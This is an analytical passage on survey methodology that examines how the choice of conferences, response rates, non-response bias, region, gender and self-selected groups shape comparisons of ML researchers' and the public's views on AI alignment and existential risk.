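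The simplest test would survey only the public and show the explanation to half of them. If the explanation alone produced the gap, people who don't see it should rate alignment about 0.20 points lower than people who do. If answers vary as much as they did in 2018, about 200 people in each half would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large. In 2018, 783 people rated the item, and all of them saw the explanation.

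## How the choice of conferences and respondents changes the answers

Even if researchers and the public answered identical questions, the gap between their answers would depend on which researchers the survey team invited and which replied. The 2019 team invited authors from two technical conferences, and other teams have chosen whom to invite differently.

### Whom each list includes

| Survey | People on the list | Response rate | Mostly left out |
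|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Somewhat above 15% | Product engineers, ethicists, social scientists, AI researchers outside ML |
| The 2019 survey with the alignment rating | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 17% | The same groups |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | A random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 17% | The same groups |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at NeurIPS, ICML, three other conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR) | 15% | Product engineers, ethicists, social scientists |
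| University College London, 2024 | Authors of papers in four computer-science categories of an online archive | About 4% | Engineers who don't publish, and ethicists and social scientists who publish elsewhere |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences who live in the US | About 13% | Everyone outside the US, and engineers who don't present at conferences |

These lists are a poor way to find people who build AI products but don't write papers about them. An engineer who decides which requests a chatbot should refuse has more say over its values than most people who write theoretical papers, but she would get an invitation only if she also published or gave talks. O'Donovan and colleagues expect it to become harder to hear from researchers as companies, which have reasons to be secretive, take over more of the field.

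Ethicists are also scarce on most of the lists. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the 2023 survey left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. If the 2019 team had invited authors from such conferences, the rating for bias in hiring would probably have been higher. The effect on the alignment rating is harder to predict, because some ethicists see alignment as a distraction from present harms, while others would count those harms as failures of alignment.

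Pew Research Center and the London team used broader lists that also include people who study AI's effects on society. The London team found 43,325 articles with 165,226 authors and emailed a random sample of 99,516 authors, in English only.

General attitudes were similar in a survey that drew its respondents from a different kind of list. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose work O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, found AI scientists through a database of journal articles, and 2,352 replied. About 21% of the scientists were positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public, and 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

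In 2023, AI Impacts expanded its survey from two conferences to six, which provided the best test of whether the choice of conference matters. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the other four. The two groups' forecasts for when machines could do every task better than people differed by only three months. For most individual tasks, such as folding laundry, the difference was under seven months. The largest difference, about six years, was in the forecasts for automating every occupation, which respondents expected to take almost a century.

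These comparisons cover the timing of AI progress, not the importance of alignment. But the median answers about extinction also stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, despite the longer list of venues. All six venues publish mainly technical research, so the results suggest that surveying one technical conference instead of another would produce similar answers. They don't show that ethicists or product engineers would answer the same way.

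Results sometimes differ even between surveys of the same two conferences. In 2016 and 2022, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of highly capable AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. In 2019 the median was 2%. A difference of a few percentage points between surveys of different conferences may therefore have little to do with which conferences were chosen.

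### How much non-response could matter

A response rate depends on what counts as a response. The 4% for the London survey is the share of invited people whose answers the team analysed (4,260 of 99,516). O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the same survey because they count everyone who started it. About 5.3% finished it, and the team then kept only those who had agreed on the consent form to take part. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 18% of people with working email addresses opened the questionnaire and 14% finished it. Both rates are between two and three times those of the London survey.

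Payment probably explains part of this difference. The London team offered none. AI Impacts first offered $50 to one small random group and nothing to another. After the paid group responded at a much higher rate, AI Impacts offered the $50 to everyone.

A simple formula gives the size of non-response bias:

*error in the average = share who didn't reply × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)*

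In 2019, 83% of the invited researchers didn't reply, and those who rated alignment gave it 2.35 on average. If the non-respondents would have averaged about 2.59, a modest 0.24 points higher, the average for all the invited researchers would have matched the public's 2.55. Non-response alone could therefore, in principle, have produced the whole gap. The gap among all those invited could equally be twice as large, if the non-respondents would have averaged 2.11.

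The 2019 team found that respondents had a lower average h-index than non-respondents (14.4 against 19.7), so they were on average less established. An h-index of 14 means that 14 of a researcher's papers have at least 14 citations each. Respondents were also more likely to work in universities (80% against 68%).

Correcting for the surplus of university researchers would change the average rating for alignment by less than 0.01, because researchers in industry rated it almost the same. The effect of seniority is harder to assess. Mitchell suspects that surveys like these attract junior people, who get less email and are keener to be heard, and the h-index figures support this.

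In 2023, seniority made little difference to researchers' views of extreme risks; 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among those who had spent at least twenty years in their field. If these longer-serving researchers also rate alignment lower, a sample with too few of them would make the researchers' rating slightly too high.

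Grace and colleagues made a similar check in 2023, using public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people in industry were 61% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%. Most of these traits had no detectable connection with beliefs about when highly capable AI would arrive or how it would turn out, but women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad.

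Such checks can cover only what is public online, such as a researcher's employer and citations. They usually can't cover the researcher's opinion of alignment, which is the trait that could bias the results most.

### Whether worried researchers answer more often

Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that people who worry about AI are unlikely to have inflated her results much by being more willing to respond. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known it would ask about extinction. Of those who started, 95% reached the end, and people answered on average 96% of the questions they saw. Grace also points out that even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out and another 5% had skipped the extinction question, including them would leave the median answer at 5%.

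Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. People who had thought so little about the danger are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it.

Grace thinks AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that some other researchers refuse because they dislike the survey's subject. But she doubts that safety researchers make up a large part of the sample, because only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of such machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

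Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions. Figures in an appendix to the 2023 results suggest a much larger difference, but they look wrong. According to the appendix, 71% of people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Given the sizes of the two groups, those percentages amount to about 1,000 people. But only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave 10% or more, which would leave about 30 among the roughly 1,000 who had thought a moderate amount.

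Leaving out the most engaged respondents shows that the 5% median wasn't due to them. The median might still have been different if more sceptics had replied. Thomas Dietterich, one such sceptic, declined to take part.

Grace asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey why they hadn't responded. Only twelve answered, and two of them mentioned objections to the consequences of such research. She infers that objectors could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks this unlikely.

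Suppose she is right about the 10%, every objector would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and all other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The share of researchers giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. To bring the median below 5%, objectors would have to make up about 16% of non-respondents. The informal poll's two out of twelve, or 17%, is consistent with this, but twelve people are far too few to provide evidence for it.

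There were probably fewer objectors, because only 492 people opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them left in protest, they made up about 3% of non-respondents. Others may have recognised the organisers and never opened it, but it is hard to believe there were several times as many. Grace's argument holds up reasonably well for the median. It is weaker for the share of researchers who gave high estimates, because each added sceptic would lower that share.

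These checks concern AI Impacts' surveys and may not apply to the 2019 survey, which had its own invitation and respondents. But if worried researchers were more likely to answer in 2019, their replies would have raised the alignment rating and made the gap with the public look smaller than it was. This kind of bias therefore can't explain why researchers rated alignment lower than the public did. As an invented example, suppose that a tenth of the 2019 non-respondents were sceptics who would have rated alignment at 1, and that the rest resembled the respondents. The average for everyone invited would be about 2.24 instead of 2.35, and the gap would widen to 0.31.

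Grace suggests a direct test, which is to pay some researchers much more than $50 so that people who would otherwise have ignored the survey take part. If they gave the same answers as other respondents, there would be less reason to worry about the majority who never reply.

### Where researchers took their first degrees

Conference lists include researchers from many countries, and their alignment ratings seem to vary by region. In 2019, the average rating was 2.18 among researchers with a first degree from North America, 2.23 for Europe and 2.51 for Asia. The US public rated alignment at 2.55.

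Taken at face value, these figures put researchers educated in Asia almost level with the American public and those educated in North America 0.37 points below it, compared with an overall gap of 0.20. The North American figure is the fairer comparison with a sample of Americans, so the gap between researchers and the public within the United States could be nearly twice the overall gap. The researchers' average rating would also depend on who attends a conference, rising by about 0.03 for each additional ten percentage points of researchers educated in Asia in place of the other two groups.

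However, each regional average comes from only 36 to 55 answers. If ratings varied as much within each region as they did overall, each average has a standard error of about 0.10 to 0.13. The difference of 0.33 between researchers educated in Asia and in North America is then roughly twice its standard error. Three regions and thirteen issues give 39 such comparisons, and about two of them would look this large by chance even if region made no difference.

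The small samples also mean that the near-match between Asian-educated researchers and the public could be due to chance. These researchers' true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 below the public's to 0.2 above it. The gap for North American-educated researchers is more certain, at about three times its standard error.

Later results give some support to the regional pattern. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a median extinction estimate of 10% among researchers educated in Asia and 5% among those educated in North America or Europe. But on the question that everyone answered, about extremely bad outcomes, the median was 5% in all three groups.

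Even a reliable regional difference would be hard to interpret, because someone who studied in Beijing may now work in California, and the groups may also differ in age, employer and research field. There is also no matching rating from the public in Asia to compare with the regional figures.

### A sample that was 91% male

Men made up 91% of the 2019 respondents and rated the issues about 0.28 points lower than everyone else did. In a sample that was half women, the share of men would be 41 percentage points lower. If the same difference in ratings applied to alignment, its average rating would rise by 0.41 × 0.28, or about 0.115 points, from 2.35 to roughly 2.465, which would close more than half of the gap with the public.

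This calculation uses 0.28, the average difference over all the issues, but the difference for alignment could be larger or smaller. If the proportions matched the whole sample, only about 14 of the 156 people who rated alignment would have been women or non-binary, too few to check the difference for alignment. The calculation also assumes that the few women who replied are typical of the women who would be in a balanced field, and that men's opinions would stay the same if more women joined them.

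Rebalancing the sample by gender doesn't give a better estimate of what ML researchers think. Most of them are men, so a representative sample should be mostly male. The only correction needed is for women's lower response rate. If women were as under-represented among respondents in 2019 as in 2023, they made up about 13% of the people invited in 2019, compared with 9% of those who replied. Correcting for this would raise the alignment rating by only about 0.01.

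Rebalancing is relevant to the separate question of whether being a researcher *causes* people to rate alignment lower. A group of male accountants might also rate it lower than the public does, for reasons unrelated to knowledge of AI. To find out whether research experience matters, analysts should compare researchers with people who resemble them in other ways.

ML researchers differ from the public in more than gender. Zhang and Dafoe found that Americans who were male, wealthy, educated or experienced with technology were more likely to support developing AI, and most ML researchers have at least three of these traits. Matching the public to researchers on all four would probably lower the public's rating and shrink the gap further.

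Zhang and Dafoe have published the individual answers to their survey. An analyst could therefore give more weight to educated men with technical backgrounds until the public sample resembled the 2019 researchers, then recalculate the public's rating for alignment. Outside analysts can't reweight the researchers to resemble the public, because the researchers' individual answers are confidential.

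Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show whether working in AI makes people more relaxed about it or whether people who are already relaxed about AI are more likely to choose a career in it. A survey that followed students from before their first machine-learning course into their careers could separate these possibilities.

### Conference authors, safety leaders and a lecture audience

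The choice of respondents has its largest effect on estimates of existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave such estimates and agreed to have their answers published. A month later, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard University lecture (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares gave the lecture, which was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written.

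| | Conference authors | AI safety meeting | Harvard lecture audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
| People | 1,321 | 59 | 89 |
| Median estimate | 5% | 25% | 40–60% band |
| Cause of the outcome | Future AI advances | Not specified | Future AI advances, with companies "largely unimpeded" |
| Deadline | None | Before 2100 | None |
| Form of answer | Any percentage | Any percentage | One of seven bands |

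The 40–60% band is from before the lecture. Afterwards, the median rose to the 60–80% band.

The lowest estimate anyone gave at the safety meeting was 5%, which was the typical answer among conference authors. Most attendees worked on these dangers because they thought them serious, and the organisers had chosen whom to invite. Their answers are useful for understanding that community, but not for estimating what AI researchers in general believe.

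The Harvard audience was also self-selected, since these people chose to spend a weekday evening at a lecture about a book with that title. Half of them worked outside academia, and only 9% were faculty or academic researchers. About 180 people attended, but the table includes only the 89 who completed the survey both before and after the lecture. It therefore omits people who left early, perhaps because they were unconvinced.

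The questions and dates explain some of the differences. The Harvard question told people to assume that companies would develop AI without much outside interference, which makes a bad outcome more likely. It also offered a middle option labelled "roughly a coin flip", a natural choice for someone with no idea. The conference authors answered more than two years before the other two groups, and AI progressed rapidly in between, so some of them might give higher numbers today. The 2100 deadline in the safety meeting's question should, if anything, have lowered the estimates there.

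Another question at Harvard, worded exactly as in two earlier surveys, was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the lecture, 93% of the audience agreed. Kestin and Soares note that 70% of American voters had agreed in a 2023 poll, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had in a 2024 student survey. Wording can't explain the difference of more than fifty points between the lecture audience and the students. Some opinions may have changed between the surveys, but much of the difference must come from who answered.

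In 2022, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked several groups the same question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report the medians. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%, AI experts gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. The specialists' median was more than twelve times the superforecasters', though only 15 specialists took part.

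People who rate existential risk as high don't always want more work on alignment. Those at the safety meeting were asked whether their community should put more or fewer resources into preventing misaligned AI from taking over, on a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more). On average they slightly favoured less (−0.14). They were much keener to put more into preventing people from using AI to seize power (+0.78). Some may have thought that work on misaligned AI was already well funded compared with the alternatives. Those who expected advanced AI later were the most inclined to cut back.

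If the 2019 team had surveyed a safety meeting instead of two large conferences, researchers might well have rated alignment higher than the public did. A few more safety specialists at the conferences would have made much less difference. Even if every specialist had given alignment the maximum score of 3, specialists replacing ordinary respondents would have had to make up about 31% of the sample to close the gap with the public.
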